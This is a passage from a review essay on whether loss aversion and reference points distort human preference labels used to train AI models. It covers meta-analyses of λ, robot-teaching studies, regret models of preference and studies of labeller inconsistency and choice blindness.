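where w₊ and w₋ are the weights the person gives to an even chance of winning and of losing, and α is the exponent of the value function.

The median student's answer in 1992, a gain of $101 against a loss of $50, gives a λ of 2.02 as a simple ratio. Applying the median exponent of 0.88 lowers it to 1.86. Also applying the median weights, which treat the even chance as 42% for the gain and 45% for the loss, lowers it to 1.72. Because the estimate of λ depends on the assumed exponent and weights, many experiments also collect certainty equivalents, the sure amounts that people consider as good as a gamble over gains alone or losses alone. These help to estimate the exponent and the weights separately from λ.

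Some researchers estimate one exponent for gains and another for losses, which makes λ depend on the unit of currency. With exponents of 0.88 and 0.80, a λ of 2 for amounts in dollars becomes 2.9 for the same amounts in cents, although the person's choices are the same. Brown and colleagues tabulate the functional form of 522 estimates, and 112 of them have this problem.

### Replications and averages

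Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 results have largely replicated. In 2020 a large team put 17 of the original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. The 1979 argument relied on comparing answers to pairs of questions. Of the 13 comparisons the team tested, 12 replicated, although most effects were smaller. The exception was a test of the reflection effect, in which people avoid risk over gains but seek it over losses. Prospect theory could account for 91% of the choices, and 47% of all choices fitted prospect theory but not expected utility theory. These results are not direct evidence about λ, because the questions cover six other effects, such as the pull of certainty and the overweighting of small probabilities.

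The published version of the meta-analysis, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), is the largest synthesis of λ estimates, combining 607 from 150 papers. The mean is 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. That range excludes both 1, which would mean no loss aversion, and 2.25, the estimate from Tversky and Kahneman (1992).

The estimates have a long upper tail, so their median, 1.69, is lower than their mean. In the 85 cases with both a mean and a median across participants, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71, so a minority of people with very high estimates pulls the means up. Estimates also differ between papers by more than chance would produce, with a standard deviation of about 0.74, so a λ of 1.2 or 2.7 in a new setting would not be surprising. The design features that Brown and colleagues recorded explain only 14% of the variation.

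Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts*, found a much lower average of 1.31. They used only published experiments with mixed gambles whose raw data they could obtain, which left 19 estimates from 17 articles, and they fitted the same version of prospect theory to all of them. This removes the differences in method that complicate the larger synthesis, but the sample is small.

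Selective publication could also have pushed the average up. In the larger synthesis, estimates of λ from unpublished papers are about 0.27 lower than those from published ones, though that difference could be due to chance. The most precise estimates lie between 1 and 2, which might suggest that imprecise low estimates were never published. Brown and colleagues doubt this, arguing that because λ cannot fall below zero, low estimates would look more precise than high ones even without selective publication.

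Neumann and Böckenholt's (2014) synthesis of research on consumer brands, which Brown and colleagues summarise, may be the closest to labelling. A shopper choosing a brand compares finished products with several attributes, much as a labeller compares two answers. The synthesis pooled 109 estimates from 33 studies and found a λ of 1.49, or 1.73 after accounting for differences between the estimates. Brown and colleagues had hoped to cover riskless choice too, by using the gap between what people will pay for an item and what they will accept to give it up. They left those papers out because few had set out to estimate λ, so their own figure of 1.955 comes mostly from gambles.

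The differences between these averages matter for two earlier examples. In the first, a labeller reads two medical replies, of which A is better overall, and judges them against whichever they read first. In the second, a model must either guess or admit that it doesn't know.

| λ | Chance of picking A after reading A first | Chance of picking A after reading B first | Confidence needed before guessing |
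|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no loss aversion) | 73% | 73% | 50% |
| 1.31 (re-estimated experiments) | 83% | 67% | 57% |
| 1.69 (median estimate) | 92% | 58% | 63% |
| 1.955 (mean estimate) | 95% | 51% | 66% |
| 2.25 (1992 median) | 97% | 44% | 69% |

Reading order affects the choice whenever λ is above 1. But it reverses the labeller's preference only if λ exceeds 2, and all three averages are below 2.

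### Small stakes and different people

David Gal and Derek Rucker argued in 2018 that psychologists had treated loss aversion as a general law on weak evidence. For example, owners often demand more for an object than buyers will pay, but inertia could explain this gap just as well as loss aversion could. Eldad Yechiam re-examined the early studies and argued that they gave little support for loss aversion when stakes are small. Collins reviews these criticisms in *The case against loss aversion* (2019) and concludes that the effect typically appears when the stakes are large enough to matter and rejecting a bet is not the status quo.

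Kellen Mrkva and colleagues replied in 2020 with data from more than 17,000 people. They found loss aversion even for small sums, and it was greater among people who were older, less educated or less knowledgeable about what they were choosing. The critics answered that the selection of gambles had biased the results towards loss aversion.

This objection is hard to dismiss, because the choice of gambles limits what an experiment can find. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) describe an earlier survey of a general population that offered 56 gambles and reported a median λ of 2.38. None had a negative average payoff, so participants could not show that they would accept an unfair bet. The range of amounts also matters. Experimenters commonly offer larger gains than losses. A loss of $20 may seem large when it is the worst outcome, while a gain of $20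 may seem ordinary when other gains reach $40. Spektor notes in *Absolute and relative stability of loss aversion across contexts* that a change of context made loss aversion disappear or even reverse in some studies.

Chapman and colleagues avoided the restricted menu in three surveys that used real payments and representative samples of Americans, 3,000 people in all. One question offered an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. The bet loses a dollar on average, yet 60% of the first sample took it, compared with 28% of students at the University of Pittsburgh. Economists the researchers polled beforehand had predicted 31% for the students and 30% for the public. Fondness for gambling alone does not explain the public's choice, since only 39% preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a sure $5.90.

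A single question can't separate loss aversion from the curvature of the value function, so the researchers used an adaptive procedure that updated its estimate of each person after every answer and used that estimate to choose the next question. Its starting estimate was that people are considerably loss-averse, but it classified 57%, 47% and 55% of people in the three representative measurements as loss-tolerant (λ below 1). Among students, the share was between 16% and 32%. Loss aversion was more common among people who scored well on tests of cognitive ability. Over six months, each person's estimate was about as stable as the usual measures of risk aversion, or more stable.

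These results conflict with Mrkva's finding on education and with the meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues, in which general populations have a higher λ than students. The restricted menus of earlier surveys could explain part of the conflict, but nobody has yet settled it. Evidence on age is no clearer. Gupta and Mukherjee pooled seven studies in *A Meta-analysis of Age-related effect on Loss Aversion* and found an association whose direction depended on how they coded age.

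A developer therefore can't assume that labellers share one λ, or that every λ is above 1. For a labeller with a λ of 0.5, the first medical reply they read is at a disadvantage, because the second one's gains count for more than its losses. This labeller picks A only 50% of the time after reading A first, but 82% of the time after reading B first. Suppose half the labellers have a λ of 0.5 and half have a λ of 1.955. The pooled labels would favour A 72% of the time in one order and 66% in the other. A developer who checked the pooled labels would find only a small effect of reading order, even though the effect was large for every individual, so the check has to be run on each labeller separately.

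### Risk, complexity or confusion

In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) questioned whether these experiments measure attitudes to risk and loss at all. Participants saw 100 boxes containing sums of money. In the lottery version, the computer opened one box at random and paid its contents. In the "mirror" version, it paid the average of all 100 boxes, so there was no risk. If 90 boxes held $25 and the rest held nothing, the lottery gave a 90% chance of $25, while the mirror paid $22.50 for certain.

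In the loss aversion questions, half the boxes held a loss of $10 or $15 and the other half held a gain that rose from one choice to the next. Participants said how large the gain had to be before they would take the boxes instead of nothing. In the lotteries, their answers implied a λ of between 1.5 and nearly 2. In the mirrors, a λ above 1 is a mistake, because someone who turns down 50 boxes with −$10 and 50 with $14 gives up a certain $2. Yet loss aversion was about 80% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes was 97% as strong. People who showed more of these patterns in one version also tended to show more in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. Oprea concluded that much of what looks like a taste for or against risk consists of mistakes people make when something is hard to value.

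A re-analysis by Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, challenged this conclusion. It reports that 75% of participants made errors on the comprehension questions. The other 25% mostly priced the mirrors correctly and the lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Uri Simonsohn added on the blog Data Colada that about 21% of all participants valued some prospect above a strictly better one, such as a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

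Confused answers can look like prospect theory. Someone who picks at random from a list of prices will land near the middle on average, which is too high for a 10% chance of $25 and too low for a 90% chance. Random answers can also look like loss aversion, because they usually imply a λ above 1 when most of the gains on a list exceed the loss. According to *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, which announced a revision of the critique, this kind of noise also explains the correlation between answers about lotteries and answers about mirrors.

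Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, replied that the result depends on using the median. Among people who made no comprehension errors, the mean valuations of mirrors still deviated from the correct values in the direction prospect theory predicts, and so did about three-quarters of the individual valuations that were wrong. The comprehension questions were also meant to teach, and participants made fewer errors as they went through them. Both sides are describing the same data, in which most people who understood the task valued mirrors correctly and most of the rest erred in the direction prospect theory predicts.

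Newer experiments favour the critics. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, ran risky tasks and similar risk-free tasks with more than 4,000 people. They studied two familiar patterns, caution over small stakes and the common ratio effect. In the common ratio effect, people who prefer a sure prize to a larger one that is more likely than not switch to the larger one when both chances shrink in proportion. To address confusion, they stressed in some conditions that the risk-free tasks involved no risk, and they also checked whether each person had understood each task. With either approach, both patterns remained strong in the risky tasks and became much weaker in the risk-free ones. They didn't estimate λ, so their result counts against Oprea's general explanation but doesn't settle whether it holds for loss aversion.

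If Oprea is right, a labeller comparing two long answers could appear loss averse because the comparison is difficult, even though the labeller risks nothing. If the critics are right, the gambling experiments are better evidence of real attitudes to risk, but they give less reason to expect the same behaviour from a labeller reading finished text.

### The sure option as reference point

Most estimates in the large meta-analysis take zero as the reference point. In *Reference-Point Theory*, Mellers and Yin (2023) propose that a person choosing between a sure thing and a gamble uses the sure thing as the reference point, and that the person's feelings about it determine whether losses or gains get more weight. People who feel good about the sure thing tend to be loss-averse, while people who feel bad about it often give more weight to an improvement than to an equal deterioration.

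In the first experiment, 776 people considered two jobs. In one version, one job had a certain salary of $50,000 and the other had an even chance of paying $40,000 or $60,000. Another version started from $30,000, and others varied the commute, the winter temperature or the safety of the city. Participants chose a job and rated how they would feel about each option and each outcome on a scale from −5 to 5. A person was loss-averse if the worse outcome lowered their rating by more than the better outcome raised it. Two further experiments used a choice between public-health programmes and fair bets with stakes from $5 to $500. In all three experiments, people's feelings about the options and outcomes helped predict their choices.

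The rating scale may exaggerate the pattern. Someone who rates the sure thing at 3 can go up only two points for a better outcome but down eight for a worse one, so a person who feels gains and losses equally could appear loss-averse. The ratings did help to predict choices, which is some reassurance but doesn't remove the problem.

Other evidence suggests that how much people value an option depends on the alternative. In a 2021 paper in Science, Joshua Peterson and colleagues used neural networks to search for the theory that best predicted people's choices between nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles. The most accurate theories allowed a gamble's value to depend on the gamble it was paired with. Neither prospect theory with a fixed reference point nor a random-utility model with one score per option allows this.

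### From gambles to answers

Labellers normally don't gain or lose money depending on which answer is better. If the critics of loss aversion are right about small stakes, this should weaken the effect. Brown and colleagues found no difference between monetary and other rewards, but 154 of the 185 studies they classified used money alone, so they had little data for the comparison. The brand-choice estimates of 1.49 to 1.73 are probably a better starting point for labelling than 2.25, though shoppers, unlike labellers, spend their own money.

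When labellers aren't given probabilities, there is little room for probability weighting, but they may still be loss averse. Researchers also can't use the standard method of measuring loss aversion, which is to raise the possible gain from a bet, for example by $2 at a time, until the person accepts it. The quality of an answer can't be raised in measured steps like these.

Labellers also make many quick judgements, which could increase or reduce the loss aversion that appears in their data. Haste adds noise. On a price list, random answers can create the appearance of loss aversion, but in a choice between two answers they pull the proportions towards 50% and hide it. Making decisions one at a time can also encourage loss aversion itself. Investors who consider each result separately see more losses than those who look only at the total, and they become more cautious. *Decision Flexibility,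 Not Information Feedback, Explains Myopic Loss Aversion* (2026) reports two experiments that varied separately how often people received results and how often they could change their investments, and found that the frequency of decisions produced the caution. Labellers decide on every item, so they could be affected even though they often hear nothing about the outcome. However, the finding may not carry over fully to labelling, because labels do not offset one another as an investor's gains and losses do.

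The most serious obstacle to applying these estimates to labellers is that their reference point is unobserved. In the brand-choice studies, λ was lower when researchers used an external reference point, such as the other prices on display, than when they used one from the shopper's memory. That would suggest a smaller λ for a labeller who compares an answer with the one beside it than for one who compares it with what they have come to expect. Mellers and Yin's results also raise the possibility that whether losses outweigh gains depends on the quality of the starting answer. A labeller who starts from a good answer might give more weight to what the other one lacks, while one who starts from a bad answer might give more weight to what the other one improves. A single λ above 1 would then fit the first labeller but predict the wrong direction of asymmetry for the second.

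## Evidence from people who teach robots and simulated agents

The main obstacle to testing text labellers for loss aversion is that nobody knows the true quality of a chatbot's answer. Experiments with robots and simulated agents avoid this problem because the researchers set the rewards themselves, in points or dollars, and explain them to the participants. They can then compare people's choices with the best choices under those rewards. Some of these experiments test prospect theory directly by having people choose between a safe action and a risky one. Others ask people to judge short stretches of an agent's behaviour, which is closer to labelling, but these studies compare the standard model with alternatives other than prospect theory.

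### Working with a robot under stated risk

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, compared two models of a person who shares a task with a robot. In the noisily rational model, which extends Bradley-Terry to any number of options, the chance that a person takes an action is proportional to exp(b × expected reward), where b is choice sharpness. The risk-aware model replaces expected reward with the 1992 prospect-theory value, which adds five parameters: the loss-aversion coefficient λ, two exponents (one for gains and one for losses), and two probability-weighting parameters (also one for each). When there are two actions, the noisily rational model can't give the one with lower expected reward more than a 50% chance of being chosen, however noisy the person is.

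In the first study, 30 people recruited online imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. If they ran a red light they would get a $500 ticket, and if they stopped they would be late and pay a different fine. The light turned red 95% of the time in one version and 5% in another. Most people stopped in both versions, although stopping was the worse choice on average in the 5% version. The two models predicted behaviour equally well in the 95% version, but the risk-aware model did much better in the 5% version. People made the better choice 93% of the time when the options were far apart in value, which shows that they were taking the payoffs into account.

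Probability weighting explains why people stopped, but loss aversion doesn't. Every outcome in the story was a fine or no fine, so λ multiplies the value of both options and only makes the choice between them more consistent. With the 1992 median figures, a 5% chance of a loss is weighted as about 11%, and a person would pay about $41 to avoid a 5% chance of a $500 ticket, even though the expected loss is $25. The curves that Kwon and colleagues fitted to the data also show drivers overestimating both the chance of a red light and the cost of running it. They plotted the curves without listing the parameters, so there is no λ to compare with the estimates from gambling experiments.

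In the second study, a person and a robot arm stacked five cups into a tower. A stable tower always earned 20 points. An unstable one collapsed 80% of the time and otherwise earned 105 points, for an average of 21. A large majority of the 50 online participants chose the stable tower, and ten people who worked with the real robot built it in 75% of trials.

Prospect theory with the 1992 median parameters predicts the opposite choice, so this result supports the theory less than it appears to. Measured from zero, 20 points have a value of 14.0 and 105 points a value of 60.1. The weighting function treats the 20% chance of success as 26%, which makes the unstable tower worth 15.7, more than the 14.0 for 20 points. The risk-aware model could match the data only because its parameters were not fixed at the 1992 values. For instance, lowering the exponent from 0.88 to below about 0.81 is enough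 to reverse the prediction.

Loss aversion has no role in that calculation, because neither tower can lose points. It would matter if people treated the sure 20 points as already theirs, as Mellers and Yin's theory of reference points suggests. The unstable tower would then offer a 20% chance of gaining 85 points and an 80% chance of losing 20, and anyone with a λ above about 1.4 would refuse it. The tower results are therefore consistent with loss aversion if the sure option is the reference point, but Kwon and colleagues did not fit that model.

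The more flexible risk-aware model also scored better on their measure of accuracy, the logarithm of the KL divergence between actual and predicted choices, where lower is better. It scored −5.7 for driving and −8.7 for the online tower task, against −3.3 and −1.3 for the noisily rational model. But they scored each model on the same choices they had used to fit it. With only two actions, the data for each condition amount to a single percentage, which a model with six adjustable parameters can match almost perfectly. The significance tests for these scores compare 30 draws of the fitted parameters, not the participants, so they can't show whether other people would choose the same way.

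A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix is a fairer test. Seventeen people played two maze games. Each maze had two versions with different rewards, one with a 95% chance of occurring and the other with a 5% chance. Kwon and colleagues fitted the models to each person's moves in one game and used them to predict that person's moves in the other. The risk-aware model predicted better. In the test maze, 12 of the 17 players chose a 5% chance of 25 points over a sure 2 points, although the gamble was worth only 1.25 points on average. In another choice, 15 players took a nearly certain 0.9 points over a path that gave 1.6 but carried a 5% chance of losing 10, although the riskier path was slightly better on average. Overweighting rare outcomes explains both choices, whereas loss aversion could explain only the second.

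The better predictions also helped the robot work with people. Each of the ten people in the laboratory built ten practice towers, then one with each version of the robot. The risk-aware version reached for cups that suited a stable tower, so it got in the way less. People finished sooner with it and rated it as more efficient. Its arm also travelled a shorter distance, though with so few participants that difference was only borderline statistically significant. However, a robot that counted which tower people usually built during practice would have made the same prediction, so we can't tell from the improvement why people preferred the stable tower.

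In all these tasks, people knew the payoffs and could read, observe or learn the probabilities. Probability weighting, the part of prospect theory with the best support here, is therefore the least relevant to text labellers, who have no such probabilities to consider.

Newer work in robotics has not yet filled the gap. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, built prospect theory into a Bradley-Terry learner for robots that move among people, where collisions are rare but serious. When risk-sensitive users supplied the preferences, this learner recovered much better rewards than one that assumed people care about average outcomes. But the users were simulated, and Tung and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work. *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) is a pilot study on a narrower subject, the perception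 of probability.

Behaviour that looks loss-averse can also come from good planning. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) studies agents with no bias at all, which value rewards linearly and plan perfectly but must avoid a catastrophic state. When conditions are improving, such an agent plays safe near the catastrophe, even if the risky action has the higher immediate payoff. When conditions are getting worse, it gambles. A step down costs more than a step up brings, because it also puts future rewards in danger. Far from the catastrophe, the ratio of the two settles at

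λ = (z^(−k) − 1) / (1 − z), where z is between 0 and 1 and solves d × [p × z + (1 − p) × z^(−k)] = 1

Here p is the chance of moving up one step, k is the number of steps in a fall, and d is the factor by which the agent discounts each later period. With p = 0.6, k = 1 and d = 0.95, λ is 1.8, which is within the range of estimates from gambling experiments. This explanation doesn't apply to the tower task, which ended after one choice. It is plausible when people judge part of a longer task, because they have good reason to think about what happens next.

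### Regret as a rival to both theories

To train an agent from preferences, developers usually show a labeller two short segments of behaviour and assume that the labeller compares the total reward in each, known as the partial return:

P(1 over 2) = σ( total reward in 1 − total reward in 2 )

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how far each segment falls short of the best the agent could have done. They call this shortfall regret. If the environment is predictable, the formulas are

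regret = V*(start) − [ total reward + V*(end) ]
P(1 over 2) = σ( regret of 2 − regret of 1 )

where V* is the total reward that a perfect agent would collect from a given position onwards. Suppose every move costs one point and the goal is ten moves away, so V*(start) is −10. An agent that takes two steps towards the goal has a total reward of −2 and ends where V* is −8, so its regret is zero. An agent that takes two steps in the wrong direction also has a total reward of −2, but it ends where V* is −12, so its regret is 4. The partial-return model predicts an even split between these segments. The regret model predicts that 98% of labellers will prefer the first.

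Knox and colleagues collected preferences about a delivery van on a grid of streets. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move had a small cost that a coin on the road could offset. Participants learned these values by driving the van, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments. The researchers recruited 143 people online, then removed 58 for failing a comprehension test and 35 for preferring, at least once, a segment in which the van hit a sheep, which left 50. The second exclusion removes careless participants, but could also remove people unusually tolerant of losses.

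Regret fit the remaining 1,812 preferences better than partial return did. On preferences held out from fitting, the average loss was 0.620 for partial return, 0.573 for regret and 0.693 for guessing. These losses correspond roughly to giving each choice people made a probability of 54%, 56% and 50%, so even regret was a weak predictor of individual choices. Among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's prospects more, with a correlation of at least 0.3.

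The regret model also learned better rewards from small sets of labels, while both models did well with large ones. The comparison included a second batch of pairs that the researchers had collected specifically to help the partial-return model. Without that batch, the partial-return model learned rewards that led to worse driving than random moves.

The regret model resembles prospect theory in that it scores a segment against a reference point, V*(start), the best achievable result. But it gives losses no extra weight. No segment can beat the best achievable result, so there are losses but no gains, and multiplying all the losses by λ would have the same effect as raising choice sharpness. If people judge behaviour by this standard, this kind of data can't show whether they are loss-averse.

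In one analysis, Knox and colleagues tested the reference point itself by fitting a model with separate weights for a segment's starting position, total reward and ending position. The regret model requires these weights to be −1, 1 and 1, and partial return requires 0, 1 and 0. The fitted weights, scaled so that the largest is 1, were −0.53, 1 and 0.94, and the loss fell to 0.548. People accounted almost fully for the ending position, but adjusted for the starting position only about half as much as the regret model requires. This is some evidence that people judge behaviour relative to a reference point. It could also mean that participants found the best possible result hard to work out, since the researchers designed the task to make optimal behaviour difficult to identify.

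Regret and prospect theory make different predictions when chance is involved. For uncertain environments, Knox and colleagues define regret by the expected result of each action, so a sound decision has no regret even if it turns out badly. A bet with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10 gains 0.5 on average, so someone who judges by regret would approve of taking it whether it won or lost. A labeller with a λ of 2.25 who measures gains and losses from zero would advise against the bet, because they would value it at 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 22.5, or −5.75. The delivery task had no chance events, so its data count against the partial-return model but can't show whether regret or prospect theory is right.

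### Changing the question or the labeller's beliefs

Some of the same researchers later tried to make people's choices fit a given preference model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned participants to a control group or to a group encouraged to judge by either partial return or regret. In one experiment they displayed the relevant number beside each segment, which isn't possible in practice because it requires knowing the true reward. In others they taught people to calculate the number, or changed only the question. When they changed only the question, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", the partial return group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table gives the share of choices that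 each model predicted correctly, with the control group first.

| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 39 to 43 | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Teaching people to calculate it | 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Teaching it, then testing in a new game | 10 | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Changing only the question | 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

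Regret was the better predictor in all four control groups, which supports the 2022 finding. People also found it more natural. In the second experiment, those who learned to use partial return rated their agreement with it at 4.2 out of 7, while those who learned regret rated theirs at 6.3. Perhaps for this reason, it was easier to move people towards partial return than to make them follow regret more closely. Most groups had nine or ten people, though, so a few individuals could account for much of the difference between groups.

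Even a change of wording shifted the labels of people who knew the rewards and had no reason to value them differently. A labeller's choices therefore depend on how they interpret the question, as well as on their values and any bias. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not model risk aversion, and their experiments could not have tested for a reference point at the start of a segment, because both segments in each pair began in the same place and V*(start) cancels out of the comparison. In a further experiment, which added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random location, new questions produced no significant shift towards the model they were meant to encourage.

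Teaching people to follow the assumed model did not always improve what the system learned. After people learned to judge by partial return, their labels fitted that model much better, but the rewards inferred from those labels led to comparatively poor behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a weakness of partial return. Adding the same amount to the reward for every move doesn't change which of two equally long segments has the higher partial return. But it can turn a penalty of one point per move into a gain of one point, and an agent with that reward would earn the most by never reaching its destination.

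*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, the study of labellers' beliefs mentioned earlier, modifies the regret model by replacing the perfect agent with the agent the labeller imagines. If the labeller expects mediocre driving, a segment can be better or worse than that. Gains are then possible again, so a separate weight on losses could affect the labels, although the paper doesn't include one.

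Its human study used videos from a driving simulator. Some participants first watched a car drive well, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. The car drove legally in both clips of each pair, but in one it drove faster and with less margin for error. The researchers recruited 259 people and, after attention checks and balancing, analysed 46 in each group. They used only answers given with extremely high confidence.

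People who had seen the crashes leaned more towards the cautious clips than people who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who had seen crashes was 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

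Loss aversion would make people cautious about a car that might crash, but so would an ordinary estimate of the danger. Suppose overtaking gains one point if it succeeds and loses 20 if the car crashes. A neutral labeller approves of overtaking if the chance of a crash is below 4.8%, while one with a λ of 2.25 approves only if it is below 2.2%. A video that raised the perceived chance from 3% to 6% would make the neutral labeller stop approving, while the loss-averse labeller would disapprove in both cases. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how likely each person thought a crash was. This study measured beliefs by asking people which skills the car should learn and having GPT-4 score their written answers for safety concerns.

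The regret model's success is limited evidence about chatbot labelling, where regret and partial return can make the same predictions. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that the two models' predictions are identical if both segments start in the same place, end the task and involve no chance. Two answers to one prompt meet these conditions if the labeller treats each answer as the end of the exchange. The predictions can differ if the labeller considers where the conversation might go next, or compares two unfinished attempts at a long task, one of which has left the agent in a better position to complete it.

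## Evidence from people who label language-model answers

Research on people who label text provides good evidence that labels are unstable, so that a person may judge the same answers differently on another day. It also provides some evidence that labels depend on presentation, such as wording, layout or order. Neither finding implies loss aversion. Random noise makes labels unstable even without a reference point, and someone who favours whichever answer is on the left responds to presentation without giving losses extra weight.

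### How often labellers repeat a choice

The most direct measurement comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people want chatbots to use personal details from earlier conversations. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Ten returned three days later and judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). Agreement was 74% where they had originally called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better, but with so few comparisons, this difference could be due to chance.

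A random-utility model also predicts that labellers will sometimes contradict their earlier choices. A labeller who picks the better answer with probability p on each occasion makes the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². This equals 0.68 when p is 0.8, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.4 with choice sharpness set to 1. Someone with one fixed score for each answer and an ordinary amount of noise would therefore produce this result, and would also repeat strong preferences more often than weak ones. The result is therefore not evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. We can learn little from a single change of mind, because a labeller who switches after an experimenter reorders the answers might have switched anyway.

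Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for repeated judgements in PRISM, a public dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers. They found 44 cases in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart, on a 100-point scale, to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They class 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, responses from people with no opinion to report. They class another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form when asked, from whatever seems relevant at the time. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

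The researchers assigned these categories based on their own reading of the content. They reasoned that nobody could have a stable preference about a greeting, so an inconsistent score for one had to be a non-attitude. They also examined only inconsistent cases, so the 44 cases can't be used to estimate how common inconsistency is. Ghafouri and colleagues report a rate of 20% for a looser set of near-duplicates, in which 136 of 683 pairs received scores at least 15 points apart. But in 71 of those 136 pairs the prompt or the answer differed, and a different answer can deserve a different score.

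### Choice blindness and reversed labels

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has replaced one's choice with the rejected option. Psychologists first demonstrated it with photographs of faces. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with chatbot answers. Each of 50 people recruited online compared 20 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset. After half of the comparisons, a new page showed the chosen answer and asked for reasons. On four of these ten pages, the rejected answer appeared instead, labeled as the participant's choice. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people objected to none.

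The reasons they wrote suggest that the swap actually persuaded fewer of them. In 42 trials the explanation drew on the swapped answer. One participant rejected an answer that called Lucifer a planet, then praised it as specific and accurate. In 69 trials the explanation fitted the participant's original choice, and in another 71 it was too vague to match either answer.

A person can show choice blindness and still have a stable preference. Wu never asked anyone to make the same comparison twice, so participants might well have chosen the same answer again. They also could not see the two answers side by side on the second page, and some may have trusted the website over their own memory. The 91% figure is not an error rate for training labels, because ordinary labelling does not swap people's choices afterwards. The experiment does suggest that many labellers' preferences are too weak for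 them to notice or contest a reversal.

Wu reversed a random share of the labels in the same dataset, which has 160,800 training pairs, to measure how wrong labels affect a reward model. In a model with 86 million parameters, the reward margin, which is the average lead of preferred answers over rejected ones, halved when 16% of the labels were wrong. In a model with 2 billion parameters, it halved at 33%. The smaller model's accuracy in ranking test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30% reversed. A developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss the shrinking margin.

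The Bradley-Terry model predicts much of this difference between margin and accuracy. Suppose labellers choose answer A over answer B 80% of the time. If 16% of the labels are then reversed at random, the recorded share falls to 70%, and the fitted reward difference shrinks from 1.39 to 0.87. With 33% reversed, it shrinks to 0.41, but A still has the higher reward. Random reversals shrink the differences between rewards, while accuracy depends on their order. Halving the margin therefore weakens the reward relative to an unchanged penalty β, but it doesn't destroy half the information.

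When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the signal almost disappeared, whereas reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it largely intact. Loss aversion would also mostly affect the labels on close pairs, because a reference point can change the outcome of a close comparison more easily than a clear one. However, it would change only some of those labels, while Wu reversed every label in the group, so the result doesn't show how much harm loss aversion would do.

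### Wording and format

The second dataset Ghafouri and colleagues studied, PluriHarms, contains people's ratings of how harmful requests to a chatbot are. Three pairs of requests had the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, someone gave 100 to a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

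Ghafouri and colleagues attribute these differences to the wording. But nobody in PluriHarms rated the same wording twice, so the data can't distinguish an effect of wording from random variation in a labeller's ratings. The average ratings suggest that much of the variation was random. They were 6.2 for both versions of one request, and 48.2 and 49.3 for the two versions of another. Only the reactor requests had clearly different averages, at 79.6 and 64.7.

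A small survey by the same researchers tested the effect of wording more directly, with 15 people and two pairs of equivalent requests. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points across the two pairs, but the shift was statistically significant for only one pair. Two participants (about 13%) changed a rating by 15 points or more, so they must have contributed a good deal to the average shift. The survey makes it plausible that wording affects ratings, but it doesn't establish how large or common the effect is.

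Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five labellers who voted on whether each prompt was harmful. Their best-known finding is that removing the less consistent labellers changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In their detailed results, panels drawn from the more consistent half reached a different verdict from panels drawn from all labellers on 17 prompts, and panels drawn from the less consistent half did so on 11. The study did not include a randomly chosen half for comparison, which would have shown how many verdicts change by chance.

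Their measure of inconsistency is also indirect. It compares the spread of a person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, with the spread of a random set of the same person's ratings. Someone who separated dangerous questions about privacy from innocent ones could therefore appear inconsistent. The more consistent half of the labellers rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistent labellers are more permissive, but people who see harm in everything related to a theme would also have less spread in their ratings.

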